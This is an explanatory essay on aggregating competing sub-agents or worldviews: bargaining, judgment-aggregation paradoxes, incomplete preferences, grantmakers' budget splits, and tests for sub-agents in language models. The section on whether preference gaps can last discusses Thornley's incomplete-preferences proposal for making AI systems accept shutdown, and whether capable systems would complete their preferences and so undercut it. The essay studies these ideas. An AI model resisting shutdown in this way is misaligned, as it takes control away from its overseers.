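An invented example suggests why no model size, including a medium one, is obviously right for Jenny. Suppose James's Poverty and Animals sub-agents have equal weights and disagree about three either-or decisions. The table shows how much each sub-agent gains by winning each decision. Losing a decision is worth 0.

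| Decision | Value to Poverty | Value to Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a small grant | 6 | 4 |
| Which charity's board James joins | 4 | 6 |
| Which job he takes | 20 | 5 |

Under Nash's formula, James should toss a coin if he considers the grant alone. If he considers the grant and the board together, Poverty gets the grant and Animals gets the board, for a product of 6 × 6 = 36. If he adds the job, Poverty gets the job and Animals gets the grant and the board, for a product of 20 × 10 = 200. Letting Poverty keep the grant as well would give only 26 × 6 = 156. So who gets the grant depends on how many other decisions James considers with it, and adding a fourth might change the result again.

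Newberry and Ord find the same dilemma in their parliament. If it takes up narrow decisions separately, it may make a series of choices that is dominated, meaning that another available series is better according to every theory. If it takes up all the decisions together, this problem disappears, but the combined decision becomes too complex for the parliament to give practical guidance.

Newberry and Ord trace the dilemma to a feature they otherwise like: a theory doesn't get more delegates for implying that more is at stake. The parliament therefore provides no way to tell when a theory should lose on a small issue today in return for winning on a large one next month. They think some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach either lets tiny chances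 of huge payoffs dominate, gives them too little weight, or makes choices that don't form a consistent ranking across situations.

They advise convening the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options. This is sensible, but James can't use it to decide whether the grant and the job belong in one session. A shared vote budget would help, since each of Jenny's sub-agents could put all its votes into the choice with 19 points at stake, and nobody would have to list the combinations. But it would also bring back the problems of vote budgets, including the chance to drain a rival's votes.

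### What the decision-maker is able to decide

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that the size of the model need not be arbitrary. Their proposal, decisionism, builds on work by the philosopher Brian Hedden and holds that a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. No one can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, except perhaps people who know they are about to die. But almost anyone in Jenny's position could decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should choose among the four combinations and take (9, 9).

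This handles the original case well. Under their theory, if Jenny had to treat the choices separately, each of the four combinations could in principle be permissible, including the one worth −9 to both sub-agents. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't specify exactly what makes someone able to decide on a plan, and they are only "cautiously optimistic" that the approach will work.

Checking whether decisions fit together is less helpful when different sub-agents control them. Suppose Utilitarian decides whether to kill the one person and Common Sense decides where the money goes. Utilitarian gets 1 point more by killing, wherever the money goes. Common Sense gets 1 point more by giving to the homeless, whether or not Utilitarian kills. If each follows its own interest, both score −9, when both could have scored 9. This is the same problem as in James's first example, where neither sub-agent would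 fund the shared project.

If their responsibilities are swapped, Common Sense lets two people die and Utilitarian funds the extinction work, so they reach (9, 9) without communicating. The sub-agents' aims and weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in results comes entirely from which sub-agent controls which decision.

We can't clearly judge the bad arrangement by decisionism until we say whose abilities count. If the sub-agents can make a binding deal, or somebody can overrule them, the whole decision-maker can decide both matters and should choose (9, 9). If neither is possible, nobody can decide on the pair, and each sub-agent faces its own small world. An organisation could then excuse bad combinations of decisions by keeping its departments from talking to each other.

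The best reply is probably that dividing up control is itself a decision. If a charity's board could have let two departments coordinate, the charity was capable of a better plan, and a decisionist can criticise the board for not doing so. The reply doesn't work for a decision-maker whose parts were never under common control.

Decisionism also makes the answer depend on memory and attention. James gives the small grant to Poverty if he can hold only two decisions in his head, but to Animals if he uses a spreadsheet and can manage three. Kaczmarek and colleagues could accept this, because they want a theory that advises people with limited minds. But James should then expect his decisions to change as he gets better at planning, even if he learns nothing new about ethics or the charities.

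### When the group contradicts itself

Decisions can also clash because they rest on statements that can't all be true. Suppose Poverty, Animals and Future have one vote each and are considering a disease that may spread from farms. They all agree that James should fund a remedy if the risk is high and the remedy works, and should not otherwise.

| | The risk is high | The remedy works | Fund the remedy |
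|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animals | Yes | No | No |
| Future | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All the sub-agents agree that the remedy should be funded if both reasons for funding it hold. A majority accepts each reason, but a majority also rejects funding the remedy. The majority's answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each sub-agent's own answers are consistent.

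List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. It generalises a puzzle that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims. Each claim therefore passes by two votes to one, but all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

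Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet four conditions at once, which List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out as follows:

- The rule works for every possible combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- It always produces consistent and complete group judgments.
- It treats all members equally.
- It settles each statement using only the members' judgments on that statement, and applies the same test to every statement.

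The theorem applies when the group has to judge at least two separate statements and a compound of them, such as "the risk is high and the remedy works". The last condition is the natural one to give up. James could let the sub-agents vote on the two reasons and draw the conclusion himself, which would lead him to fund the remedy. If he let them vote only on the conclusion, he wouldn't fund it. He could also keep the vote against funding and overrule the majority on one of the reasons.

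Choosing the method is another way to control the agenda. Voting on the reasons favours Poverty here, but it gives Animals a motive to lie. If Animals claims that the risk is low, that view wins by two votes to one and James doesn't fund the remedy, as Animals wanted.

Contradictions of this kind can build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September, it has to vote on whether to cut other spending, but its earlier promises limit the answers it can consistently give. The order of the votes may therefore determine which policy it has to abandon. James could contradict himself in a similar way by accepting in one year's grant report that a remedy works, then relying on the opposite the next year without new evidence.

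He doesn't need to check everything. List explains that majority voting can produce a contradiction only if the issues include three or more statements that can't all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. The majority cycles discussed earlier are a special case. A vote on a single yes-or-no question can't produce a contradiction. Neither can a weighted majority vote in which one sub-agent has more than half the weight, since the result always matches that sub-agent's consistent judgments.

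*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the paradox also doesn't arise if the sub-agents can be placed in a single line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of sub-agents, the middle one is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as that sub-agent's. The three sub-agents above can't be lined up this way, because each is alone in its answer to one question and would have to be at one of the line's two ends.

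### From contradiction to certain loss

A contradiction in James's records may never cost him anything. It becomes expensive if he acts on each majority judgment separately. Suppose a bookmaker offers him three bets, each costing $70 and paying $100 if it wins:

- The risk is high.
- The remedy works.
- At least one of those two statements is false.

If each sub-agent is more than 70% confident in its judgments, every bet gets two of the three votes, and James pays $210. At most two of the bets can win, so he gets back no more than $200 and loses at least $10 whatever the facts are.

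James can avoid this by averaging the sub-agents' probabilities instead of counting yes and no votes. If all three are certain of their answers, the average probability is two thirds for each of the first two statements and one third for both being true. These figures are consistent, and they make each bet worth about $67, so James refuses all three.

James could also give every sub-agent a veto. Future would block the bet on the risk, Animals would block the bet on the remedy, and Poverty would block the last bet. Vetoes would protect him in the same way from what economists call a money pump, in which a trader exploits a majority cycle by charging him a small fee for each swap until he is back where he started with less money.

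*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a general defence of committees with vetoes. Its example is a two-member committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if neither member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

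The committee has incomplete preferences over the two toppings, meaning that it neither ranks one above the other nor treats them as equal. If it were indifferent, it would swap them freely, and a tiny bonus would decide its choice. Its choices are also path-dependent, because what it picks depends on what it had before.

No trader can take the committee's money through a cycle of swaps, even though it may seem to contradict itself by keeping pepperoni one day and mushroom the next. Every swap it accepts leaves all the members at least as well off as before, so it can't end up with the option it started with and less money. Wentworth adds the converse result that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options are equivalent to those of some committee of this kind. Path-dependent choices also fit the model if the description of each option includes whatever hidden facts affect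 later choices. In a financial market, for example, the hidden fact is how wealth is distributed among the traders.

This argument shows only that the committee won't accept a loss. The committee could still refuse trades that would eventually help all its members, as Jenny's sub-agents did when they bargained separately.

### Contracts that complete the preferences

Wentworth later decided that the first argument had missed this second problem. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell imagine having to share a pizza, where each can veto any change. These are their utilities.

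| Topping | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the change. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

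John and David can fix this by signing a contract in advance. John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Each may lose from one of the trades, but together the trades turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones.

The promises may need adjusting if one kind of offer is more common than the other. In an invented case with 100 evenings, David and John start with mushroom on 50 and anchovy on 50. They are offered anchovy on 10 of the mushroom evenings and pepperoni on 20 of the anchovy evenings. Without a contract they refuse every offer, and David averages 2 points an evening while John averages 1.5. If both promises always apply, John's average rises to 1.8 but David's stays at 2. If a coin toss decides whether David's promise applies on each occasion, they average 40 mushroom, 50 anchovy and 10 pepperoni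 pizzas. David then averages 2.1 points and John 1.6, so both do better than they would without a contract.

Wentworth and Lorell think this generalises. They say a group has strongly incomplete preferences if it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. Such a group can gain from a randomised contract like the one above, so it has a reason to keep signing contracts until its preferences have no such gaps. At that point, a single utility function describes its choices. If they are right, veto committees tend to turn into the simpler design described at the start, one agent with one set of goals. They add that an outsider who arranged the contract could charge a share of the gains.

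They also list some weaknesses in the argument. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or a training process chose the contract for them. The value of holding a particular pizza can change as offers run out. Members who expect different offers might not agree on the terms, although they could bet with each other. The argument also assumes that bargaining over the contract doesn't break down.

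### Whether the gaps can last

The dispute matters to some AI safety researchers because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down. His proposal would be less likely to work if capable systems had a strong reason to make their preferences complete.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the problem comes from using vetoes short-sightedly. An agent with incomplete preferences could instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the agent never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. If it has mushroom and can see that trading for anchovy now will lead to pepperoni later, it makes both trades. It can still have no preference between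 anchovy and pepperoni when they are the only choices.

Thornley argues that an agent that can't see the later trade has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know it is missing anything. Missing the pizza is like not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win.

Wentworth objects that an agent looking ahead may not know which offers will come, and that small decision trees with known offers are a poor model of the world. Thornley extends the rule to cover uncertainty. If swapping A for B has a 50% chance of leading to an improved version of A, the agent compares A with a gamble that yields either B or the improved A, and may have no preference between A and the gamble either.

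Another commenter thinks the agent should take the gamble, because every possible result is either better than A or something the agent doesn't rank below A. Thornley replies that having no preference between two things doesn't make them equally good. Suppose A is a career as an accountant, the improved version of A pays $1 more, and B is a career as a musician. A small chance of the extra dollar is no reason to prefer a gamble that would probably make you a musician. Thornley also shows that the commenter's principle can lead to cyclic preferences, the defect that makes money pumps possible.

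Some rules about risk may still apply to incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains A and which contains B, and someone adds $1 to the left box. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you must prefer the left box because it gives the same chances of better prizes. Others disagree because, however the coin lands, you won't rank the prize in the right box below the one in the left. Even if Francis and Gustafsson are right, their principle doesn't rule out choosing the certainty of being an accountant in Thornley's example, since the gamble there offers a lower chance of being one.

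Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for agents that plan ahead. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a certain loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain, even when its preferences allow it to. An agent can achieve both with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that wasn't worse than another currently acceptable plan at an earlier point. The results also hold under uncertainty if the agent works backwards from its possible later choices.

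Following such a rule for long enough doesn't necessarily complete the agent's preferences, even though each arbitrary choice limits the next. Petersen compares this with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that the mule preferred hay all along. Petersen proves that if an agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, its preferences can become more complete only if new options appear. Even then, the number of options that the agent can't rank against each other limits how much more complete its preferences can become.

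A critic in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* says that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent settles everything when it picks its first plan. The disagreement is partly about what the word "preference" means. If an agent arbitrarily commits to one plan among several, it behaves from then on much like an agent that preferred that plan. Whether it has gained a preference depends on what it would have done if chance had picked another plan.

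A more important difference for James is that Thornley and Petersen describe a single agent that can follow one rule, whereas his sub-agents may each keep a veto. Suppose David and John have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. Making both trades would raise David's utility from 1 to 2 and John's from 2 to 3. But once they have anchovy, David's utility is 3, and trading for pepperoni would lower it to 2. If he still has a veto, he will block the second trade, leaving John with a utility of 1. John can foresee this, so he vetoes the first trade.

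A committee of sub-agents therefore needs a binding agreement even to follow the Caprice Rule. The agreement only has to prevent plans that are worse for some members and better for none, so it can be much narrower than a contract that permanently ranks every option. The members can continue to disagree about everything else. If James can enforce such an agreement, he doesn't need to merge his sub-agents into one.

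### A checklist for James

For each important decision, James should first write down the alternatives, how each sub-agent ranked them, the facts he relied on, and the later decisions he could already foresee. He should then ask the questions below about decisions that share money, facts or commitments.

| Question | If the answer is yes | What James can do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sub-agents rank the combined result differently, with no available alternative that helps one and harms none? | Harmless disagreement | Leave the decisions alone |
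| Could he have planned another combination that was better for at least one sub-agent and worse for none? | Missed trade | Decide the matters together, or enforce a deal between them |
| Do the decisions rely on statements that can't all be true? | Contradiction | Use averaged probabilities, or choose in advance whether to vote on reasons or conclusions |
| Would he accept a series of offers that together leave him worse off whatever happens? | Exploitable loss | Judge the offers as a package and refuse it |

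The same decisions can fail more than one test. The three bets, for example, rest on a contradiction and guarantee a loss. James should deal with an exploitable loss first, because anyone who notices it can take advantage of him repeatedly. A missed trade usually costs him only once, but it can cost him again if he keeps the same separate budgets and still pays different prices from each for the same result.

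A change of direction isn't necessarily a fault. James may have funded a clinic last year and refused to fund an identical one this year because his credences changed, or because his sub-agents had already used up their budgets. If his sub-agents can veto changes, he might keep supporting the clinic only because he already supports it. Before calling these decisions inconsistent, he should check what he knew and what he had already committed to when he made them. In hindsight, he will nearly always find a better combination of decisions, but a missed trade counts against his procedure only if he could have found it beforehand.

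## Applying the model to a real budget

James's budget is invented, but at least one large grantmaker has divided real money along similar lines. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, described its approach as worldview diversification. (The organisation announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025; see Coefficient Giving, 2025.) A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It combines moral values with views about facts and methods, so these sub-agents can disagree about all three. Diversifying means putting substantial money behind every worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

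### Why divide the money at all?

The 2016 case rests partly on diminishing returns. Suppose that one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and that putting ten times as much money into any of them does only twice as much good. Let X be the good that a tenth of the money does in one of the other nine. Splitting the money evenly does 5X + 9X = 14X, while giving it all to the best worldview does 2 × 5X = 10X.

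This argument doesn't need sub-agents, since a single agent maximizing a weighted sum would also spread the money. It also fails once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest, and the gaps may be much larger. Open Philanthropy estimated that its top-rated health charity could save a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. Someone who valued the two equally would think the campaigns 10,000 times better, while someone who gave hens no weight would think the campaigns worthless.

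For gaps like these, the post relies more on a second argument, which does treat worldviews as separate agents. In this argument, people with different values must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets most of it will fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. With the figures above, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others gain far more.

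In 2018, Open Philanthropy added an example of why a common scale is hard to find. Suppose a funder has 10% credence that a chicken counts for at least 1% as much as a human, and otherwise thinks that chickens count for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken's expected value is at least 0.1% of a human's, so the funder would probably give a great deal of money to animals. If the funder measures in chicken lives instead, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the funder would give the money to humans even with only a small credence in the second view.

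Separate budgets also protect rare opportunities. In another of the paper's examples, reforms for hens do as much good per dollar as five years of improved human life, and they could absorb the whole budget. A new treatment for a rare disease offers two years per dollar, a thousand times more than the usual human-focused grant. Maximizing a weighted sum would send all the money to the hen reforms, while a budget reserved for human-focused work would fund the treatment first.

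The 2016 post says the approach makes sense for large funders but not for an individual giving $100,000 a year, which is James's whole budget. He is unlikely to run out of good opportunities in any one cause.

### From worldviews to shares

The 2018 plan divided money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. Open Philanthropy expected at least half of its capital to go to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant the recommendations of GiveWell, a group that evaluates health and poverty charities. It also expected to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and scientific research. It left the size of the farm animal budget open.

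The plan based these shares partly on credences, but it also gave extra weight to worldviews with more at stake, to practical benefits such as learning, and to deals that the worldviews might have made with one another. For example, the long-term bucket might get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be high, and less if it was low. Staff would enter their own figures and compare them, but the funders would decide.

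Coefficient Giving's latest statement of its method, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The organisation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one, but says it has no precise formula. It accepts that the result won't maximise impact by any single standard.

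In practice, Coefficient Giving makes more comparisons than this suggests. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 and has historically tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within cause areas and "sometimes across" them. Some choices between worldviews remain zero-sum. Outsiders can't easily check how the shares compare with the 2018 plan. A commenter in the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes* says that the organisation now features only selected grants on its own site, and the commenter recommends an outside database.

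### The Moral Parliament Tool

With no formula, nobody can say how much of the final budget comes from the funder's weights and how much from its way of combining them. A program called the Moral Parliament Tool makes both explicit. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from the research organisation that built the program, describes its allocation rules. The program works in five steps:

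1. The user describes each worldview by the weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to things such as children's health or personal choice.
2. Someone with relevant knowledge estimates how each project's benefits divide among these things. They also estimate its scale, which is how much good it would do by the lights of someone who valued all its effects.
3. The program calculates how much of each project's benefit each worldview values.
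4. The user gives each worldview a number of delegates, which sets its weight.
5. The user chooses an allocation rule, and decides whether each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last.

In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues publish the inputs for a run in which a local government divides a COVID-19 grant among five projects. Six worldviews have one delegate each. The Social Engineer puts the most weight on the health of future societies, and the Rule of Rescue on people in immediate danger. Capabilities aims to give everyone the freedom and resources to flourish, and Redress aims to make up for past injustices in healthcare. The other two worldviews are Utilitarian and Libertarian.

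The worldviews and projects differ on six dimensions, such as the age of the people who benefit. On one of these, the Libertarian gives full weight to autonomy and a weight of 0.2 to general wellbeing. Enforcing mask mandates scores −0.2 for autonomy and 1.2 for wellbeing, so the Libertarian values it at −0.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.04. Multiplying this by the Libertarian's figures for the other five dimensions gives a score of about 0.02. The table applies the same calculation to all the published inputs, with every project at the same scale.

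| Worldview | Air filters in schools | Mask enforcement | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Capabilities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Libertarian | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Redress | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
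| Total | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 1.21 |

(Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the dimensions as additive, but multiplying fits their results better. Adding would make mask enforcement the Utilitarian's favourite, and they report that it gets nothing when each worldview spends its own share.)

The next table gives the results when each extra dollar does as much good as the one before. The exact shares for the moral marketplace can be calculated from the scores above.

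| Rule | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Picks the highest total score | Everything to vaccine research |
| Borda voting | Gives a project more points the higher each delegate ranks it | Everything to vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | Delegates approve any division that gives them enough of their best possible score (80% by default) | Only the two vaccine projects |
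| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its own sixth | A third each to research and outreach, a sixth each to air filters and antivirals |
| Maximin | Does the best it can for the least satisfied worldview | A very even split |
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the worldview with most delegates | No result, because all six are tied |

Only half the delegates supported the winner under approval voting. The maximin result is puzzling. With the scores above, maximin would put about 64% into outreach, so that run may have used other settings. Nash bargaining leaves the marketplace split as it is, because no other division would raise one worldview's score without lowering another's.

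### Does the rule matter more than the estimates?

In this run, changing the rule alone can move the whole budget from research to outreach. If outreach does 20% more good per dollar than the equal scales assumed, the rule that picks the highest total moves everything from research to outreach. In the marketplace, only the Utilitarian switches, so a sixth of the money moves. A small error in an estimate can therefore matter much more under one rule than under another. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that equal scales are a large simplification, and real projects can differ in cost-effectiveness by much more than 20%.

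The totals also depend on how each worldview's scores are scaled. The Utilitarian gives full weight to most of the dimensions, so its favourite project scores 0.67, while Redress's favourite scores 0.10. This gives the Utilitarian much more influence over the total, although each has one delegate. If we rescale the scores so that every worldview's favourite is worth 1, outreach beats research by about 3.8 to 3.4.

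Diminishing returns make the choice of rule less important. By default, the original tool models a project's value as rising with the square root of its funding. The table shows the resulting percentages for the same scores, if each worldview in the marketplace divides its sixth of the budget as though it were the only funder.

| Rule | Air filters | Masks | Antivirals | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
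| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 13 | 18 | 12 | 31 | 25 |
| Moral marketplace | 15 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 28 |

The two rules now differ by at most seven percentage points on any project's share. A funder with a large budget may therefore gain more from measuring how quickly returns diminish than from settling the philosophical dispute over which rule to use. The choice of rule matters more for James, whose budget is too small to affect the returns much.

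### Sempere's objection

Even if a funder finds satisfactory shares, keeping them the same every year can waste money. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Sempere imagines a funder with a fixed yearly budget for each of two causes. Grants to one cause produce "greens" and grants to the other produce "reds", which could stand for any two kinds of good.

Sempere works out the funder's implied exchange rate from the grants it makes and rejects. In the first year, it funds a grant worth 10 greens when the same money could have bought 2 reds, so a green must be worth more than 0.2 reds. It also funds a grant worth 3 reds when that money could have bought 5 greens, so a green must be worth less than 0.6 reds.

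The next year is worse for greens and better for reds, but the budgets stay the same. Suppose the funder now buys 2 greens with money that could have bought 4 reds. This implies a green is worth more than 2 reds, which contradicts the first year's choices.

The inconsistency left the funder with fewer reds and greens than it could have had. It could have moved money from red to green in the first year, losing 3 reds and gaining 5 greens, and then moved the same amount back in the second year, losing 2 greens and gaining 4 reds. Over the two years, it would have gained 3 greens and 1 red without spending any more. This Pareto improvement appears only when someone considers both years together, as with Jenny's two choices.

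Sempere concedes that more elaborate versions of worldview diversification could fix this by letting worldviews trade, but he regards these as hacks. He would rather the funder estimate how much it values each cause relative to the others, then spend so that the last dollar has the same value in every cause and year. He says estimation is fairly advanced in global health, at an early stage for animal welfare, and very rudimentary for the long-term future.

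### Saving and lending

One reply to Sempere is that the problem comes from fixed yearly budgets and would arise with a single worldview too. In the example, the red worldview could save its money for a better year, giving up 3 reds now to get 4 later. The green worldview could borrow from its own second-year budget, gaining 5 greens now and giving up 2 later. Each would end up where the swap would have left it, without trading with the other.

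This also means the funder only has to compare this year's green grants with next year's, and likewise for red, so it doesn't need an exchange rate between reds and greens. That is easier than comparing hens with people, but it still requires a forecast. For work on the long-term future, the comparison may be mostly guesswork.

The 2018 plan already included part of this remedy, since each bucket could save money if this year's grants fell short of its standard. But Open Philanthropy also wanted fairly stable yearly budgets, because specialist staff need to plan and grantees need to know whether support will continue. The red and green example leaves out this drawback of moving money towards the best year.

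In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the organisation expects more funding for such work later, so it wants to spend sooner. It also wanted to bring its minimum standard for grants closer to GiveWell's, because if the two differed, it could do more good at no extra cost by moving money to whichever had the higher standard. This second reason is close to Sempere's reasoning, but both sides of the comparison fall within global health and wellbeing, where a shared unit already exists.

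Spending early is risky because the later money may never come. The expected funding depends on the value of volatile assets, how much of them people give away, and how much of that goes to global health. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving judges that the amount is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero.

If a worldview can't borrow from its own future, another worldview could lend to it. But the borrower may exaggerate its urgency, and each worldview's share of the budget may change before repayment. Suppose Animals lends to Future, and Future's work goes so well that the funder becomes more confident in that worldview. Animals may get its loan back but receive a smaller share of every later budget. It might have kept more of its share by spending the money on proving its own case.

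Sempere also worries that the exchange rates set by trade would depend on each side's bargaining position and stubbornness. This is a serious problem if the funder has a true rate that it could discover by thinking harder, but there is no correct rate if the worldviews have no common scale. The funder can still object to rewarding stubbornness, and it can address this by setting the disagreement point and the bargaining rule.

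### How often could worldviews trade?

Some kinds of Pareto improvement are probably rare. With equal budgets and no diminishing returns, two worldviews will pool their money for a compromise project only if each rates it at least half as good as its own favourite. James's shared project easily met this condition, at 0.7. Rethink Priorities expects few projects to meet it when one worldview cares mainly about animals, another about people alive now and another about future generations, though pandemic prevention might appeal to the last two. Compromises should be more common among closely related worldviews, such as two that focus on animals but give different weight to fish.

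The bar for pooling is higher for a richer worldview and lower for a poorer one, as in the earlier vote with 80 delegates against 20. Diminishing returns usually raise the bar for both, but pooling becomes more attractive if a project needs a large sum before it works well.

Worldviews whose projects conflict can trade more easily. They need only a mildly attractive alternative, as with the donors who gave to Oxfam instead of to opposing campaigns. Rethink Priorities gives the example of economic development that increases factory farming. The poverty worldview might avoid the projects most likely to increase it if the animal worldview avoids projects that heavily burden poor people. Other causes rarely conflict. Money for malaria nets doesn't make most other problems worse, so its opponents have little to offer in exchange for stopping it.

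Wagers may be the most widely available kind of deal, because they can work even when the worldviews like none of the same projects and agree about the facts. Suppose Future and Animals both think there is a 50% chance that a new technology will make pandemics much easier to prevent. Future's money would do 3 points of good per dollar if the technology arrives and 1 point if it doesn't, while Animals' money always does 1 point. Animals agrees to give Future $10 if the technology arrives, and Future agrees to give Animals $12 if it doesn't. Future expects to gain 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 12 = 9 points, and Animals expects to gain 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 point. The 2018 idea of tying budgets to the risk of collapse works in a similar way. The difficulty is making the loser pay, which is easier for a single funder than for two independent ones.

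Rethink Priorities reports that bargains happen "somewhat rarely" in the Moral Parliament Tool. But the tool requires every worldview to benefit from a bargain, and it can't model bargains that extend over time, like those in Sempere's example. The rarity of bargains within one year is therefore little evidence against Sempere's view of how much a funder could gain by moving money between years.

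### Worldviews that don't fight back

These cases test allocation rules much more than adversarial conduct. In the COVID-19 run, analysts wrote down the worldviews, and the delegates vote and bargain openly according to those scores. Rethink Priorities defends this for an individual, arguing that theories can't conceal their preferences from the person who holds them. It is less sure about groups, and leaves open whether a bargaining model should let worldviews extort one another. A grantmaker's staff might exaggerate the case for their own area, but the published accounts of its method describe how staff should compare their judgments and don't report whether anyone has manipulated the process.

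Such a test could check whether a delegate gains by exaggerating its scores. In the COVID-19 example, suppose Redress's delegate reported all its scores as four times their true values. Under the rule that picks the highest total, outreach would rise to about 1.50 and research to 1.49, so outreach, Redress's favourite project, would get the whole grant. In the marketplace the same lie would achieve nothing, because Redress would still have only a sixth of the money to spend.

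## Testing whether an AI system behaves like competing sub-agents

In the examples so far, someone wrote down the sub-agents' aims in advance. A large language model learns its behaviour from text and further training, so if it contains sub-agents, researchers have to infer them from its choices or from activity inside the network. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread, because a unified system can look divided if it is noisy or sensitive to wording.

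### Three signs and their simpler explanations

A model's choices may change with the order of the questions. Competing sub-agents could cause this, since a committee whose members have vetoes tends to keep whatever it already has, and a majority can pick different winners depending on the order of the votes. But a language model may also favour whichever option comes first, or copy its earlier answers. A tester can remove both effects by swapping the options and starting a new conversation for each question, with a prompt that states what the model already holds.

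If the model still keeps what it holds, it may have a general bias towards the status quo. A committee with vetoes would accept a tiny improvement that suits every member and refuse a large gain for one member that harms another. A model with a general status quo bias should instead refuse small improvements and accept large ones.

A model may also trade the same goods at different rates in different domains. It might treat one year of human health as worth ten years of a hen's welfare in questions about grants, but a hundred in questions about laws. This could happen if different sub-agents controlled the two domains. It could also come from random variation, the wording, or a single agent that values an extra unit of a good less when there is already more of it. The tester should therefore keep the quantities fixed, repeat each question many times and use several wordings.

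The third sign is that one internal process offsets another. For example, when researchers strengthen one process in a network, a second may become more active and cancel the effect. The second process may be opposing the first, but the network might react the same way to any disturbance of that size. A system with a single goal can also make corrections, as a thermostat does. Researchers should compare the result with the effects of random disturbances of the same size, then block the second process and see whether strengthening the first has more effect. If the second process has an aim of its own, it should reach the same end by another route when researchers block its usual one.

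Passing these checks doesn't show how many sub-agents a model has, because almost any set of choices will fit if enough sub-agents are invented. The fair test is to fit the sub-agents to half of the choices and see whether they predict the other half better than a single utility function that allows for noise and wording. Consistent choices don't rule out sub-agents either, because sub-agents that keep binding contracts with each other can act exactly like one agent.

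### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2025 that intelligent agents are coalitions of sub-agents that both compete and cooperate, and that these sub-agents are coalitions too. He calls this coalitional agency. A sub-agent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. A looser standard of consistency gives fewer, larger sub-agents, such as a whole ideology.

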